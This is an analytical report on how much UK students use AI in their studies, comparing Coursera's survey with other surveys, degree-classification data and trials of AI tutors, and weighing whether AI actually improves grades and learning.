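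The UK leads in students' estimates of their own AI use, but not in educators' use. Coursera reports that 75% of American educators use AI often or always in their work, the highest proportion in any of the five countries, compared with 68% in the UK.

### Different students in each country

Online survey panels reach different kinds of students in different countries. Most UK students could easily join one, but the Indian students who do are probably more urban and better connected than Indian students in general, and may use AI more. Coursera doesn't say whether Censuswide translated the questions for Mexico and Saudi Arabia. If it did, the Spanish or Arabic word for "complete" may not mean quite the same thing as the English one.

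People in some countries may also be more inclined to agree with survey statements. In Saudi Arabia, 91% of students and educators viewed AI's impact positively, but 80% also thought that AI-assisted coursework should count as cheating, 83% worried that unregulated AI could undermine the credibility of degrees, and 77% thought their institutions were unprepared. Someone could hold all these views, but a tendency to agree with most statements would produce the same results. In the UK, 55% worried about the credibility of degrees, the lowest proportion of the five countries. This tendency affects students' estimates of a percentage less than their answers to yes/no questions, though someone eager to please might still give a high number.

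Two other surveys allow a rough comparison. The *AI in Higher Education Global Survey 2026*, by the Digital Education Council, a membership organisation that works with universities, has 45,398 responses from 35 countries, including 27,284 from students. It gives adoption by region rather than by country, so the table places each of Coursera's countries in the Council's corresponding region. YouGov surveyed students in eight countries in November 2024 for Studiosity, a company that sells AI study support to universities. Isabelle Bristow's *Student Wellbeing in the AI Era* reports how many of these students used AI "regularly" to help with assignments.

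| Country | Coursera: share of study tasks, 2025 | Digital Education Council: students who use AI, by region, 2026 | Bristow: regular use for assignments, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 48% | 85% (Europe, Middle East and Africa) | 17% |
| United States | 38% | 65% (US and Canada) | 27% |
| Mexico | Not published, "less intensive" | 92% (Latin America) | Not surveyed |
| India | Not published | 78% (Asia-Pacific) | Not surveyed |
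| Saudi Arabia | Not published | 85% (Europe, Middle East and Africa) | Surveyed, figure not given |

Like Coursera, the Digital Education Council found less use of AI among students in the US, which it groups with Canada, than in the region that includes the UK (Europe, the Middle East and Africa). Students in the US and Canada were also more likely to say they would not be disappointed if their institution prohibited AI (55%, compared with 26%).

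In the Council's survey, however, Latin America has the highest adoption, while in Coursera's, Mexico is one of the lighter users. Both could be right, since adoption and the share of tasks are different measures. The samples also differ. Mexico's largest university, UNAM, took part in the Council's survey, and CEIDE's report on the results, *Estudio DEC sobre la Inteligencia Artificial en la Educación Superior* (2026), uses answers from UNAM's own students and staff. At least some of the Council's respondents therefore came through their universities rather than from a commercial panel.

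How researchers recruit students may affect reported AI use more than which country the students live in. Coursera's figures imply that 93% of American students use AI, while the Council's figure for the US and Canada is 65%. The inclusion of Canada and the wording of the question may explain some of that 28-point gap, but the gap is almost three times as large as the one between the UK and the US in Coursera's ranking. The Council's overall adoption figure of 88% also needs care. It is higher than the figures for three of the four regions, so students in the fourth, Latin America, must have had a large weight in it.

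In Studiosity's survey, 17% of UK students regularly used AI for assignments, compared with 27% in the United States, 31% in Singapore and 38% in the United Arab Emirates. It covered 2,328 students in the UK and 3,000 in the United States, probably far more than Coursera's survey did. Coursera's survey, 11 months later, put UK students well ahead of American students. Differences between the surveys explain this more simply than a real reversal would. "Regularly" using AI for assignments is different from completing study tasks with it, and YouGov and Censuswide reached different students. Coursera can't show whether the UK overtook any other country, because its 2024 survey covered only the UK.

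## What other surveys say about how UK students use AI

Several other organisations have asked UK students about AI since Coursera's 2024 survey. None has published the share of study tasks students use AI for, so their results can't directly confirm or refute Coursera's 48%. They do show what students use AI for and which students use it most. Estimates of how many students use AI at all vary widely, with most between two-thirds and 95%.

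### The surveys and their samples

The best-known survey comes from the think tank HEPI and is sponsored by Kortext, which sells digital textbooks and AI study tools. The latest edition, *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026), covers 1,054 full-time undergraduates whom the polling firm Savanta questioned in December 2025. Some 95% had used AI in at least one way, and 94% had used it for assessed work.

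In HEPI's first edition, published in February 2024, those figures were 66% and 53%. *Student Generative AI Survey 2025* (Freeman, 2025) reports that they had risen to 92% and 88% by December 2024. Most of the growth therefore came between the first two editions. Some of it may come from changes in method, because HEPI also switched pollster, from the admissions service UCAS to Savanta, and added to the list of uses that students could tick.

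YouGov's figure was much lower. In *Two thirds of all undergraduate home students say they ever use AI*, 66% of undergraduates from the UK said they used AI for their degree, and 33% said they did so at least weekly. YouGov polled 1,027 students between 13 June and 13 July 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Quarter of students ‘believe AI-assisted work will go undetected’* (2025).

YouGov also polls students for Studiosity, a study support company. Bristow, in *How can evolving student attitudes inform institutional Gen-AI initiatives?*, reported that 64% of the more than 2,200 UK students in one poll had used AI. The figure rose to 71% in the next poll, according to FE News' *UK Student AI Use Hits 71% as 75% Face ‘AI Detector Anxiety’* (2026).

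Researchers at Edinburgh Napier University worked with seven universities in England, Scotland and Northern Ireland to survey more than 6,000 students. Of these, 32% said they didn't use AI for their studies, according to Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026). Two of the researchers, Gow and Illingworth, said in *It is a temptation to get it to do the work…* (2026) that 30% of students in the survey's early results didn't use AI anywhere, including at work and in their personal lives.

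Jisc, which provides digital services to UK universities and colleges, ran the largest survey, with over 13,000 university students in 2025/26. Its *A decade of digital insights* reports that 44% used AI tools in their learning activities, twice the 22% reported two years earlier, and that 64% used AI for accessibility or productivity. Jisc's 44% is a percentage of students, so its match with Coursera's 44% for the five countries is a coincidence.

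Wonkhe, a higher education news and analysis site, surveyed 1,055 students at 52 institutions through their students' unions. Its *Trained to stop learning* (2026) focuses on assessment and learning. Its *Appendix* (2026) reports that 57% of students who very often found their course intellectually stimulating used AI on assessed work, compared with 74% of those who found it stimulating less often.

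| Survey | When | Students | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stephenson and Armstrong | December 2025 | 1,054 | Any use, for any purpose | 95% |
| Stephenson and Armstrong | December 2025 | 1,054 | Ever used for assessed work | 94% |
| FE News, on Studiosity's poll | Published February 2026 | Over 2,300 | Use for studies | 71% |
| Times Higher Education, on the Edinburgh Napier study | 2025 | Over 6,000 | Use for studies | 68% |
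| YouGov | June–July 2025 | 1,027 | Ever use for degree | 66% |
| Wonkhe | Early 2026 | 1,055 | Use on assessed work | 57% to 74%, by how stimulating the course was |
| Jisc | 2025/26 | Over 13,000 | Use in learning activities | 44% |

### Why the estimates of adoption differ

HEPI's 95% includes AI "used for any purpose", such as jobs and hobbies. Stephenson and Armstrong's examples include Google Translate, the writing tool Grammarly and YouTube's automatic captions, so a student who has only watched videos with these captions could count as a user. Comparing HEPI's 95% with YouGov's 74% for use of any kind reduces the gap from 29 points to 21.

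In HEPI's survey, 94% of students said they had used AI for assessed work. A broad definition can't explain that figure, because the question defined generative AI as tools that produce content in response to prompts, such as ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft Copilot. But HEPI counted students as users if they ticked even one item on a list of things they might "ever" have done. People tend to remember more when they see specific examples, so the list may have raised the figure.

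The two polls agree much better on particular uses. YouGov reports each use as a percentage of the students who use AI for their degree. Converted to percentages of all students, YouGov's figures are about 53% for asking AI to explain concepts and 46% for using it to summarise sources, compared with 61% and 49% in HEPI's survey. The extra users in HEPI's survey are therefore probably light users, who recognise something they once did when they see it on a list but might not otherwise say they use AI for their degree.

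YouGov found that 66% of students used AI, while HEPI polls taken before and after it found 92% and 95%, so timing doesn't explain the gap. YouGov left out international students, but that could explain only part of the difference. Times Higher Education reports that students whose first language isn't English were especially heavy users, with 32% using AI daily and another 34% weekly. Even if a fifth of students came from abroad and all of them used AI, including them would raise YouGov's figure only to about 73%.

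Some students may also hide AI use that their university forbids. In the Edinburgh Napier study, 67% of students who used AI said they wouldn't use it for any part of an assessment if told not to, but 5.2% of habitual users admitted using it when told not to "most of the time" or "always". In their early results, Gow and Illingworth reported that more than 10% of students did this, and that a further 20% sometimes did. The difference is unexplained. Both figures depend on students admitting misconduct, so the true rate is probably higher.

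However, concealment probably doesn't explain the whole gap between YouGov and HEPI. If 95% of students used AI for their degree, about three in ten of those users must have told YouGov that they never did, even to have a concept explained. Some students also avoid AI on principle. A humanities student told Wonkhe that using AI "goes against my morals", and more than half of the students in Gow and Illingworth's survey said that ethical and environmental concerns discouraged them from using it.

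Two-thirds to 71% is probably the better estimate of how many students would say they use AI for their studies, because the YouGov and Edinburgh Napier surveys recruited students differently and got nearly the same result. HEPI's figure is more useful as an estimate of how many have ever tried it.

### Evidence on intensity

HEPI found that the share of students using AI rose by only 3 percentage points between December 2024 and December 2025, while Coursera found that the share of study tasks students do with AI doubled over almost the same period. Both can be true, because students who already use AI can use it for more of their work. Heavier use accounts for most of the doubling under Coursera's adoption figures, and would account for nearly all of it under HEPI's.

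In December 2025, HEPI asked students for the first time how they balance AI with traditional sources such as textbooks, webpages and lecture notes. Stephenson and Armstrong report that 37% leaned towards AI, including 8% who mostly used it, and 34% leaned towards traditional sources, including 13% who mostly used them. The other 29% used the two evenly.

If the five answers, from mostly traditional to mostly AI, are counted as 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% AI, the average is about 50%, close to Coursera's 48%. This supports Coursera's figure only mildly, because any five-point scale with "equal" in the middle will average near 50% if the answers are roughly symmetrical. The question was also only about sources of information, so it leaves out tasks such as planning a week.

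YouGov's results are harder to reconcile with the 48%. A third of its respondents used AI for their degree at least weekly, a third less often and a third never. Even if the weekly users had done every task with AI, the occasional users would have needed it for about 45% of their tasks for the average to reach 48%. Few people who use AI less than once a week could be doing that. Some students may have started using AI more when term began in the autumn, but more likely Censuswide's respondents were keener on AI than YouGov's, or many of them overestimated the share of their tasks they did with it.

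HEPI's respondents, too, used AI more than YouGov's. Some 53% said they used it weekly to find or understand traditional sources, and others did so daily. An average near half is believable for a group like that, but much less so for YouGov's respondents.

There is also little evidence that use increased sharply between 2024 and 2025. Seven of the uses on HEPI's list for assessed work appeared in both December polls. Going by the percentages for each use, the average student ticked 2.35 of them in 2024 and 2.43 in 2025. The proportion who generated text with tools such as ChatGPT, for any purpose, fell from 64% to 56%. These answers don't rule out a large rise in how often students use AI, because a student could do the same things twice as often without ticking another box.

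*Staff and student perspectives on GenAI in Scottish Higher Education* (McIlwhan, Drumm and Preston, 2026) found "very little change" in how often students used AI between 2024 and 2025, and contrasts this with the growth in use found by HEPI's surveys. The share of students choosing each of the five possible answers changed by no more than 3 percentage points. But the highest answer was "more than once a week", so a student who went from asking AI three questions a week to thirty would have given the same answer both times.

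Usage data from companies that make chatbots, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, can avoid some of the problems surveys have with memory and honesty. But a company's logs cover only its own product. The company can count the essays students bring to its chatbot but not the ones they write without one, so its logs aren't enough to calculate the share of study tasks done with AI.

### What students use AI for

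The table shows the percentage of all students who reported each use of AI in the Coursera, HEPI and YouGov surveys, with YouGov's figures converted as before. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Use | Coursera, UK, October 2025 | Stephenson and Armstrong, assessed work, December 2025 | YouGov, degree work, June–July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining concepts | – | 61% | 53% |
| Summarising | – | 49% | 46% |
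| Time management | 48% | – | – |
| Writing | 45% (content such as essays) | 25% (text they then edited) | 13% (sections of graded work) |
| Exam revision | 44% | – | – |
| Research | 42% | 40% (suggesting ideas) | 36% (identifying sources) |
| Structuring thoughts | – | 39% | – |
| Improving work already written | – | – | 34% |

Coursera's categories describe the student's activity, while HEPI's and YouGov's mostly describe what AI does. A student who asks ChatGPT to explain a theory might call it research in October and revision in May, so it is hard to say whether the surveys disagree. They are closest on research and furthest apart on writing, where Coursera's broader category could include anything from a first draft to seminar notes.

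Students in Wonkhe's focus groups described six ways of using AI, which cut across these categories. They used it in place of a search engine, as a tutor available at any hour, to organise their own ideas, to find errors in code or calculations, to learn things the course assumed they already knew, and to produce work quickly. Students often moved between these uses. One finance student used AI for brainstorming on modules he cared about and to produce as much of the work as possible on modules he disliked.

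Exams also affect how students use AI. A biomedical science student quoted in *Trained to stop learning* (Dickinson, 2026) studies for exams by having AI explain a topic, arguing with it and then having it quiz her. For coursework, she just wants help to get it finished.

In Wonkhe's survey, 14% of students who did not often find their course stimulating used AI for drafting and writing, compared with 6% of those who very often did. Bored students may turn to AI to get the work done, but relying on AI may also make courses less stimulating.

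### Why research use could fall while the overall share doubled

In Coursera's figures, the share of UK students using AI for research fell from 56% to 42%. This is compatible with the doubling in AI use because the share doesn't measure how much of their research students did with AI. If 56% of students used AI for a fifth of their research in 2024, and 42% used it for half of their research in 2025, the proportion of all students' research done with AI would have risen from about 11% to 21%.

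Of the students who use AI for their degree, 47% told YouGov that they often notice it making things up. But according to Stephenson and Armstrong, 35% of students said in December 2025 that false results made them less likely to use AI, down from 51% a year earlier. The proportion who had used AI to suggest research ideas stayed at 40%.

Alternatively, students may no longer think of AI search as using AI for research, because ordinary search engines now show AI answers. When HEPI added searching the internet to its list in December 2025, 36% of students ticked it. HEPI found no similar fall in research use, so a longer list of answers in Coursera's second questionnaire seems a more likely explanation than 14% of students giving up AI for research.

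### AI-generated text in submitted work

In HEPI's three surveys, 3%, then 8%, then 12% of students said they had put AI-generated text directly into assessed work. The rise from 8% to 12% is larger than chance would usually produce in random samples of this size. In each of the last two surveys, 25% said they had edited AI-generated text before including it.

In the summary of the December 2024 results, Freeman mistakenly writes that 18% of students had included AI-generated text directly in their work. The detailed results show that 8% had done so, and that 18% had edited the text with a digital tool.

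In YouGov's survey, 3% of all students said they had submitted a piece of graded work made entirely by AI without editing it, and 8% said they had submitted one after editing it. 13% said they had used AI to create sections of a piece. Many students gave more than one of these answers, so 15% had done at least one of these things.

In 2024, 10% of UK students told Coursera they had submitted AI-generated work without disclosing it. In 2025, 24% of students across the UK and four other countries admitted doing so. This isn't evidence that the practice more than doubled in the UK, because the 2024 survey didn't include the other four countries. Coursera's figures also aren't directly comparable with HEPI's 12%, which may include students who had declared their AI text or whose tutors had allowed it.

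All these figures probably miss some students. In YouGov's poll, 93% of students considered it unacceptable to create work for assessment with AI, Wonkhe reported, which gives those who do it a reason not to admit it. Among students who told YouGov they had used AI to create graded work, between 41% and 58% also called it unacceptable, depending on how they had used it. Even so, under-reporting would have to be very large to bring YouGov's 15% or HEPI's 25% close to the 94% who have used AI in some way for assessed work.

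### Differences between groups of students

The largest demographic difference in Wonkhe's survey was between men and women. The share of men using AI was more than 20 percentage points higher, and the gap remained after Wonkhe accounted for other demographic characteristics. Wonkhe doesn't say whether these included the subject studied, which could matter because more men take courses such as computing. In the Edinburgh Napier study, 59% of men and 44% of women used AI regularly.

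The gender gap in AI use may have narrowed, as Stephenson and Armstrong conclude. Times Higher Education's *Fear of being flagged by AI detectors drives stress among students* (2026) attributes recent growth partly to women and older students taking up AI. Fear of being accused of cheating may have held some women back. In December 2024, 59% of women and 45% of men told HEPI that this risk made them less likely to use AI. Women also made up 74% of the non-users in Wonkhe's survey who worried about being at a disadvantage.

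A change in the mix of men and women in Coursera's sample couldn't explain much of the doubling. Even if the share of tasks completed with AI were 20 percentage points higher for men than for women, an increase in men from 40% to 60% of the sample would raise the average by only 4 points.

Arts and humanities students use AI less than other students and are more sceptical of it, according to Stephenson and Armstrong. Only 25% of them thought AI-generated content would get a good grade in their subject, compared with about 42% of all students. A creative technology student told Wonkhe that artists are "very against AI" and programmers are "very for it".

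Students with dyslexia or ADHD told Wonkhe's researchers that AI helped them organise their thoughts, often better than their university's support did. But disabled students made up 53% of the non-users who worried about falling behind.

Students who feel they belong at their university are less likely to use AI for assessments. Dickinson reports that 51% of those who strongly agreed that they belonged didn't use it, compared with 33% of those who strongly disagreed.

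Better-off students use AI more, at least for some purposes. HEPI groups students by the occupation of their household's main earner. In December 2025, 59% of students from the higher occupational groups generated text with AI, compared with 51% of those whose main earner did manual work or was unemployed. For coding and data analysis, the figures were about 20% and 13%. Stephenson and Armstrong doubt that cost is the whole explanation, since ChatGPT has a free version.

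Wonkhe's *Disadvantage is a predictor of AI use* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Students eligible for means-tested funding were 9 percentage points less likely than others to use AI on assessed work. Among those who did use it, the most common purpose was to plan, structure and produce work. Only 17% used it mainly to understand concepts or course materials, compared with 32% of students who weren't eligible. Time pressure was a major factor for 40% of AI users eligible for bursaries and 17% of other users, according to the appendix. The survey had 1,055 respondents, but Wonkhe doesn't give the size of each group, so some may be small.

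Wonkhe offers two explanations for poorer students' lower use of AI. They may be more cautious because they have more to lose from a misconduct charge, especially if they can't afford to repeat a year. Or they may be less interested in AI and want to get through their degree in their own way. Wonkhe thinks students' written comments fit the second explanation better, but says the data don't show which is right.

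## Whether AI has improved students' grades

In the 2025 survey, 80% of UK students said their grades had improved since they began using AI, up from 52% a year earlier. The share who said their grades had improved substantially rose from 8% to 43%. Among students who reported any improvement, the share who called it substantial therefore rose from about 15% to 54%.

In its February release on FE News, Coursera wrote that students' heavier use of AI was "delivering clear academic benefits", and cited these survey answers as evidence. The survey couldn't test whether AI had improved grades, because students described their own grades and Coursera had no comparison group taking the same courses without AI.

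### What a better grade can mean

A student's grades can rise for other reasons after they start using AI. A third-year student who started using ChatGPT in their first year has also had two years of lectures, feedback and essay practice. Others start using AI after a bad mark, and their next mark is often closer to their usual one whatever they do.

Even if AI did cause the rise, the student may have handed in better work without learning more. Suppose Ben, the hypothetical student who had ChatGPT draft his essay, used to get 58 for his essays and now gets 66, while his exam mark has fallen from 60 to 52 because he gets less practice at working things out. If coursework counts for 70% of the module, his overall mark rises from about 59 to 62, taking him past 60, the usual minimum for an upper second-class mark (a 2:1). Ben can truthfully say that AI has improved his grades, although he has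 probably learned less than he would have without it.

Coursework and exam marks also diverged in a real course, though less sharply. *Integrating AI Tutors in a Programming Course* (2024) compared students who had AI tutors with the previous year's students, who didn't. The only detectable difference was in coursework worth 4.5% of the final grade. Final exam marks were statistically indistinguishable. If that coursework had been worth half the grade, the tutors might have appeared to improve students' overall grades.

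### YouGov's question about cause

YouGov's poll of UK undergraduates in summer 2025 came closer to asking whether AI had affected their marks. Of the students who used AI for their degree, 30% said their marks were better as a result, 48% thought their marks were about the same as they would have been without it, and 11% thought their marks were worse. Only two-thirds of respondents used AI for their degree, so the 30% amounts to about 20% of all the students polled.

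Much of the gap between 30% and 80% could come from the wording of the questions. A student whose average has risen from 58 to 63, and who credits harder work, would say yes to Coursera and "about the same" to YouGov. If the marks of all of YouGov's 48% had risen for other reasons, 78% of AI users would have had better grades since they started, close to Coursera's 80%. That assumption is extreme, because some students' marks stay flat or fall. If the marks of half of the 48% had risen, the total would be 54%, close to Coursera's 2024 figure but well below its 2025 one.

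The rest of the gap probably comes from differences between the respondents. Coursera's respondents seem to use AI more than YouGov's, and people who use it for half their work have more reason to credit it for their grades. Careless respondents also tend to answer yes, which would push up Coursera's figure. YouGov's question is weak too, because students have to guess what mark they would have got without AI.

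YouGov also asked students who use AI about their learning. Some 44% believed they had learned and developed more at university than they would have without AI, 32% saw no difference and 12% thought they were worse off. So more students credit AI with helping them learn than with raising their marks, the opposite of what one would expect if most of them were in Ben's position.

Stephenson and Armstrong report that 47% of HEPI's respondents were more likely to use AI because it improves the quality of their work, but only 19% because they learn more with it. About as many (20%) were less likely to use it because they learn more without it. One student said their grades had dropped because AI was getting in the way of thinking critically.

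### What degree results show

If AI were improving the grades of four in five students, more students should be graduating with first-class degrees, which usually require an average of 70. Suppose students' averages follow a bell curve, with 29% at 70 or above and 75% at 60 or above, roughly the recent pattern. If 80% of students then gained two marks each, about 36% of all students would get firsts. If they gained five marks, which seems a fair reading of "substantially", about 48% would.

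Degree results show no comparable improvement. Of the first degrees that UK universities awarded in 2024/25, 30% were firsts, one percentage point more than the year before, according to Higher Education Statistics Agency (HESA) figures in Accommodation for Students' *New statistics for 2024/25 academic year show overall decrease in student numbers*. In England, results had been falling before that. The *sector level analysis of degree classifications over time* by the regulator, the Office for Students, puts the share of firsts and 2:1s among full-time graduates from the UK at 77.2% in 2023–24, lower than two years earlier. The share of firsts alone had fallen for three years running. Jean Arnold of the Office for Students said when it announced the results that the long rise in top degrees was "continuing to slow and reverse". OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so students were taking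 up AI during the last two of the three years in which the share of firsts fell.

The comparison is imperfect because these figures exclude most of the students Coursera surveyed in October 2025, who hadn't graduated yet. Degree classifications also average marks over two or three years, so a recent improvement shows up late.

Universities have also been changing how they grade. Arnold credited the fall in top degrees to universities' efforts to make their classifications credible. If examiners become stricter while AI improves coursework, the two effects can cancel out. Degree classes also depend on the rules for combining module marks. In *OfS reports on the potentially inflationary effect of degree classification algorithms*, the regulator describes two universities, St Mary's in Twickenham and the University of West London, whose new rules would have increased their firsts and 2:1s without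 any improvement in students' work. Both changed the rules again before the regulator began investigating.

In HEPI's December 2025 survey, 65% of students said the way their university assessed them had changed a lot in response to AI, up from 56% a year earlier, and a few complained that the new assessments were harder. Replacing an essay with a supervised exam removes any advantage students gained from using AI on the essay.

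The regulator uses a statistical model to try to separate real improvement from lenient grading. According to *Regulating student awards*, it counts a change as "unexplained" if the model can't attribute it to factors such as students' earlier results or their subjects. This doesn't help much with AI, because rises caused by AI and by generous marking would both be unexplained. An expert quoted in Times Higher Education's *Rise in firsts at some English providers ‘unexplained’, warns OfS* doubted that national figures could show much about grade inflation, because it only makes sense to discuss it one degree programme at a time.

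The degree results therefore make a large rise in final classifications very unlikely. AI could still have raised coursework scores by a mark or two while universities became stricter elsewhere.

### Subjects with more coursework

AI should raise grades most where students write their assessed work at home. At first sight, Pflanz's *Subject to change*, a HEPI report from November 2026, fits this prediction. It uses HESA data to compare subjects between 2015 and 2025. The share of firsts and 2:1s rose by more than 10 percentage points in applied sciences, creative arts and computing, but by less than 3 in highly quantitative sciences. In core maths and physics modules at the Russell Group of research universities, in-person exams typically decide at least 90% of the mark.

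But most of that decade came before ChatGPT, and coursework can raise marks without AI. *Report exposes the university subjects students are getting more firsts in* (Cox, 2026), an article for the student news site The Tab, quotes Pflanz's explanation that students get higher marks when a course switches from exams to coursework, "despite no change in their actual ability". Coursework gives them more time and more sources to consult.

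The ranking of subjects also doesn't fit what AI would produce. Cox lists performing arts second, with a rise of 13.2 points in the share of firsts, ahead of computing with 12.4. AI should have helped computing students more, since ChatGPT can write their code but can't perform on stage, and arts students are among the lightest users of AI. Subjects that rose most also tended to start from lower shares of top degrees, so part of the pattern is those subjects catching up with the rest. A better test would compare the same students' essay and exam marks in the same modules, before and after late 2022.

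### The University of Maryland trial

Trials can show whether AI changes students' marks, which surveys and degree results leave open. Researchers randomly choose which students get the AI, so the groups should otherwise be alike, and then compare their results. They usually express the difference in standard deviations (SD) of students' marks. With the bell curve assumed above, 1 SD is about eight marks.

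The trial with the most discouraging result was at the University of Maryland in the US. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, October 2026) covers 2,379 undergraduates taught by 30 instructors. According to Barshay's *Same researcher, opposite results* (2026), the university's provost asked for the study before offering an AI assistant to all 40,000 students. In autumn 2025, 15 of the instructors added the assistant to their courses and the other 15 taught without it.

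In the conference version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu and colleagues report that they grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, from science to the humanities, and chose instructors at random within each group. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o inside the university's online course platform and drew on materials the instructor had selected. By default it answered questions directly, but instructors could switch it to a tutoring mode that guides students towards an answer.

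Where the instructors in a group taught the same course, access to the assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 SD. That would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile, or lower their grade by about three marks on the UK scale. Across all the courses the loss was 0.29 SD, which was not significant at the 5% level. Homework scores stayed the same or fell, whereas Ben's coursework improved with ChatGPT. The estimated loss in final grades was more than twice as large among students whose parents hadn't been to university as among other students.

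In the same-course comparison, students with access were also active on the course platform on fewer days (down 0.51 SD) and participated less in online activities such as discussions, quizzes and assignments (down 0.90 SD). If participation or missed assignments counted towards the final grade, this alone could have lowered it.

These results aren't strong evidence against AI tutors, because most of the students didn't use the assistant. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, reports that only about 15% of the students with access ever opened it, and that about 40% of those had a single session. Use was concentrated in one or two science and technology courses. Bartanen, an education professor, thinks the large negative effects aren't credible when so few students used the assistant.

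A rough calculation supports him. If the whole 0.29 SD loss had fallen on the 15% who used the assistant, each would have lost 1.9 SD on average, enough to drop a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 3%. One session with a chatbot doesn't lower grades that much. Either having the assistant affected students who never opened it, perhaps because they took it as permission to use ChatGPT, or much of the result is due to chance. There were only 30 instructors, and final grades depend partly on how strictly each one marks, so a few strict markers among the 15 with the assistant could have produced much of the difference.

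The trial is more convincing as a warning that students and instructors may not use an assistant their university provides. Most students ignored it, and only two instructors had tutoring mode switched on at the end of the term. The results give no sign that access improved anyone's grades.

### The trial at 19 universities

A larger trial, published a month later, found gains. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) followed 7,200 students, most of them in the US, over three terms from spring 2025 to spring 2026. The students were in 55 classes in applied technical subjects such as statistics, machine learning and data analysis.

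Each instructor first designed an AI aid for their own class. The aid had to go beyond what students already did with AI, so just allowing ChatGPT on homework didn't qualify. The aids included coaches that ask questions instead of giving answers, exam practice, and role-play in which students interview invented clients. Li and colleagues then randomly chose which classes would use their aid straight away and which would wait a term. They compared each class's scores with those from earlier terms of the same course under the same instructor, and checked whether scores had risen more in the classes using the aids.

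Scores in the AI classes rose by 0.32 standard deviations when Li and colleagues counted each student equally and by 0.26 when they counted each class equally. The exams were supervised and students couldn't use AI, so the gain is in what they had learned rather than in work that AI had helped to write. Students in the AI classes were no more engaged or satisfied with the course than the others.

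The size of the gain is uncertain. Only 44 class-terms (one class in one term) counted towards the result on learning, and the margin of error for the class-level figure runs from 0.02 to 0.51 standard deviations. Li and colleagues also excluded ten class-terms because students could have used AI in the assessments. This was sensible but wasn't in their preregistered plan. The instructors had agreed to take part and had training and technical support that an ordinary lecturer might not get.

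Li and colleagues attribute the contrast with Maryland to who designed the AI. In their trial, instructors built a tool for a problem in their own class, while at Maryland the university supplied a ready-made one. This explanation is plausible but untested, since neither trial compared the two approaches. The trials also measured different things, final grades in one and supervised exams in the other, and the Maryland result may be partly chance.

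Both trials measured what a course-specific tool added to students' existing AI use, because students without the tool could still use ordinary chatbots. Neither trial tested the effect of using ChatGPT on one's own initiative, as most UK students do.

### AI allowed against AI banned

A smaller experiment comes closer to Coursera's question. In *Does AI Change How Students Learn?*, a university teacher describes letting one class use AI for a semester and banning it in another, which learned study strategies that didn't involve AI. The students with AI did no better in supervised exams or in their final grades, but they felt more efficient and confident, participated more in class and intended to keep using AI.

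Two classes can differ for many reasons, including which students choose a morning class, so one experiment of this kind can't establish much. But it shows how students could sincerely report that AI had helped them when their grades were no better than other students'.

Published evidence on Coursera's own tutor, Coach, is also mainly about opinions. *Does AI deliver?* (Hudson, Rogers and Kunath, 2026) describes a trial run of conversations with Coach in six Duke University courses on Coursera. Learners and instructors recommended the tool, but the conversations were ungraded, so the results do not show whether Coach improves grades.

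### Short tutoring sessions

The best-known early success was an AI physics tutor at Harvard. Students who used it learned more than twice as much, in less time, as students in a class built around discussion, according to a SUNY textbook's summary of the 2024 paper. The researchers scheduled the short lessons and supervised the students over Zoom. The Hechinger Report doubted at the time whether even Harvard students would use such a tutor regularly on their own. Most students at Maryland, who had a different and less carefully designed tool, did not use it regularly.

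Newer experiments confirm that AI can teach well in a short session. *StudentBench* (2026) gave 2,383 people either an hour with an AI or human tutor or no tutoring, and tested them on questions from the GRE, an exam for admission to postgraduate courses, mostly in the US. It used 13 AI tutors for each section of the exam, and gains with them were statistically equivalent to gains with human tutors.

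These results show what AI can do for someone who uses it to learn, and are less relevant to a student who opens ChatGPT the night before a deadline.

### Medical students who were confident and wrong

Stephenson and Armstrong's report includes one study involving a British university. Researchers from Queen Mary University of London and universities in the Netherlands, Brazil and Canada gave four groups of medical students virtual patients to diagnose. The first group had only the cases, and the second also had feedback from lecturers. The third had the cases and an AI tool, the Isabel Clinical Educator, but no feedback. The fourth had the cases, the tool, and feedback from both the AI and lecturers.

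The students with AI and feedback did best. Those with AI alone scored lowest, below even students who had only the cases, and were the most confident. Professor Rakesh Patel, one of the researchers, compared this to giving people a powerful sports car before they can drive. The students with AI alone lacked the experience to ask the tool the right questions, relied on it too much and missed important details.

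Stephenson and Armstrong don't give the number of students or their scores, so the size of these differences is unknown. The finding still matters for Coursera's survey because it suggests that students harmed by AI may be the least likely to notice. This is a bigger problem for questions about learning, such as YouGov's, than for questions about grades, because students can look up their marks but have no record of how well they would diagnose a patient alone.

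### When AI helps learning and when it replaces it

Cognitive offloading means letting a tool do the thinking that a task was meant to train, so not all use of AI counts. In the earlier example, Chloe had ChatGPT plan her week, but her essay wasn't meant to teach her scheduling. Ben was offloading because he left the argument and the wording to AI, and those were the point of the exercise.

Most of the instructors in the trial at 19 universities tried to prevent offloading by making students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before the AI gave an answer. One instructor rewrote the instructions several times, but the AI kept answering the discussion questions. At Maryland, where the assistant answered directly by default, about 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions. Another 11% involved practice or preparing for tests, and fewer than 1% asked for feedback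 on the student's own work.

In another trial, students did better when they could use an AI tutor from the start than when they first had to work alone. They had 25 minutes to study an economics textbook before a test without the book or AI. Some could use the tutor throughout, some only after ten minutes, and some not at all. *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning* reports that access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD overall, and that students who had it from the start scored 0.21 SD higher than those who had to wait. Students with immediate access asked for help when they got stuck and built up their understanding from there.

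The difference may come from what the students had to produce. In that experiment they had nothing to hand in and could do well only by understanding the chapter before the test, so it helped to ask AI to explain a paragraph. When an essay is due, the quickest use of AI is to have it write the essay, which may raise the mark whether or not the student understands the material.

Wonkhe's biomedical science student uses AI for both exam revision and coursework. Her marks could rise in both, but only a higher exam mark would be good evidence that she had learned more.

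## Whether educators can recognise AI-written work

In the 2025 survey, 26% of UK educators were confident they could detect AI-generated work, down from 42% a year earlier. In the United States the figure was 22%. Chance alone can't explain the fall in the UK, because the margin of error on the difference is probably about 6 points. A change in the mix of educators might explain part of it.

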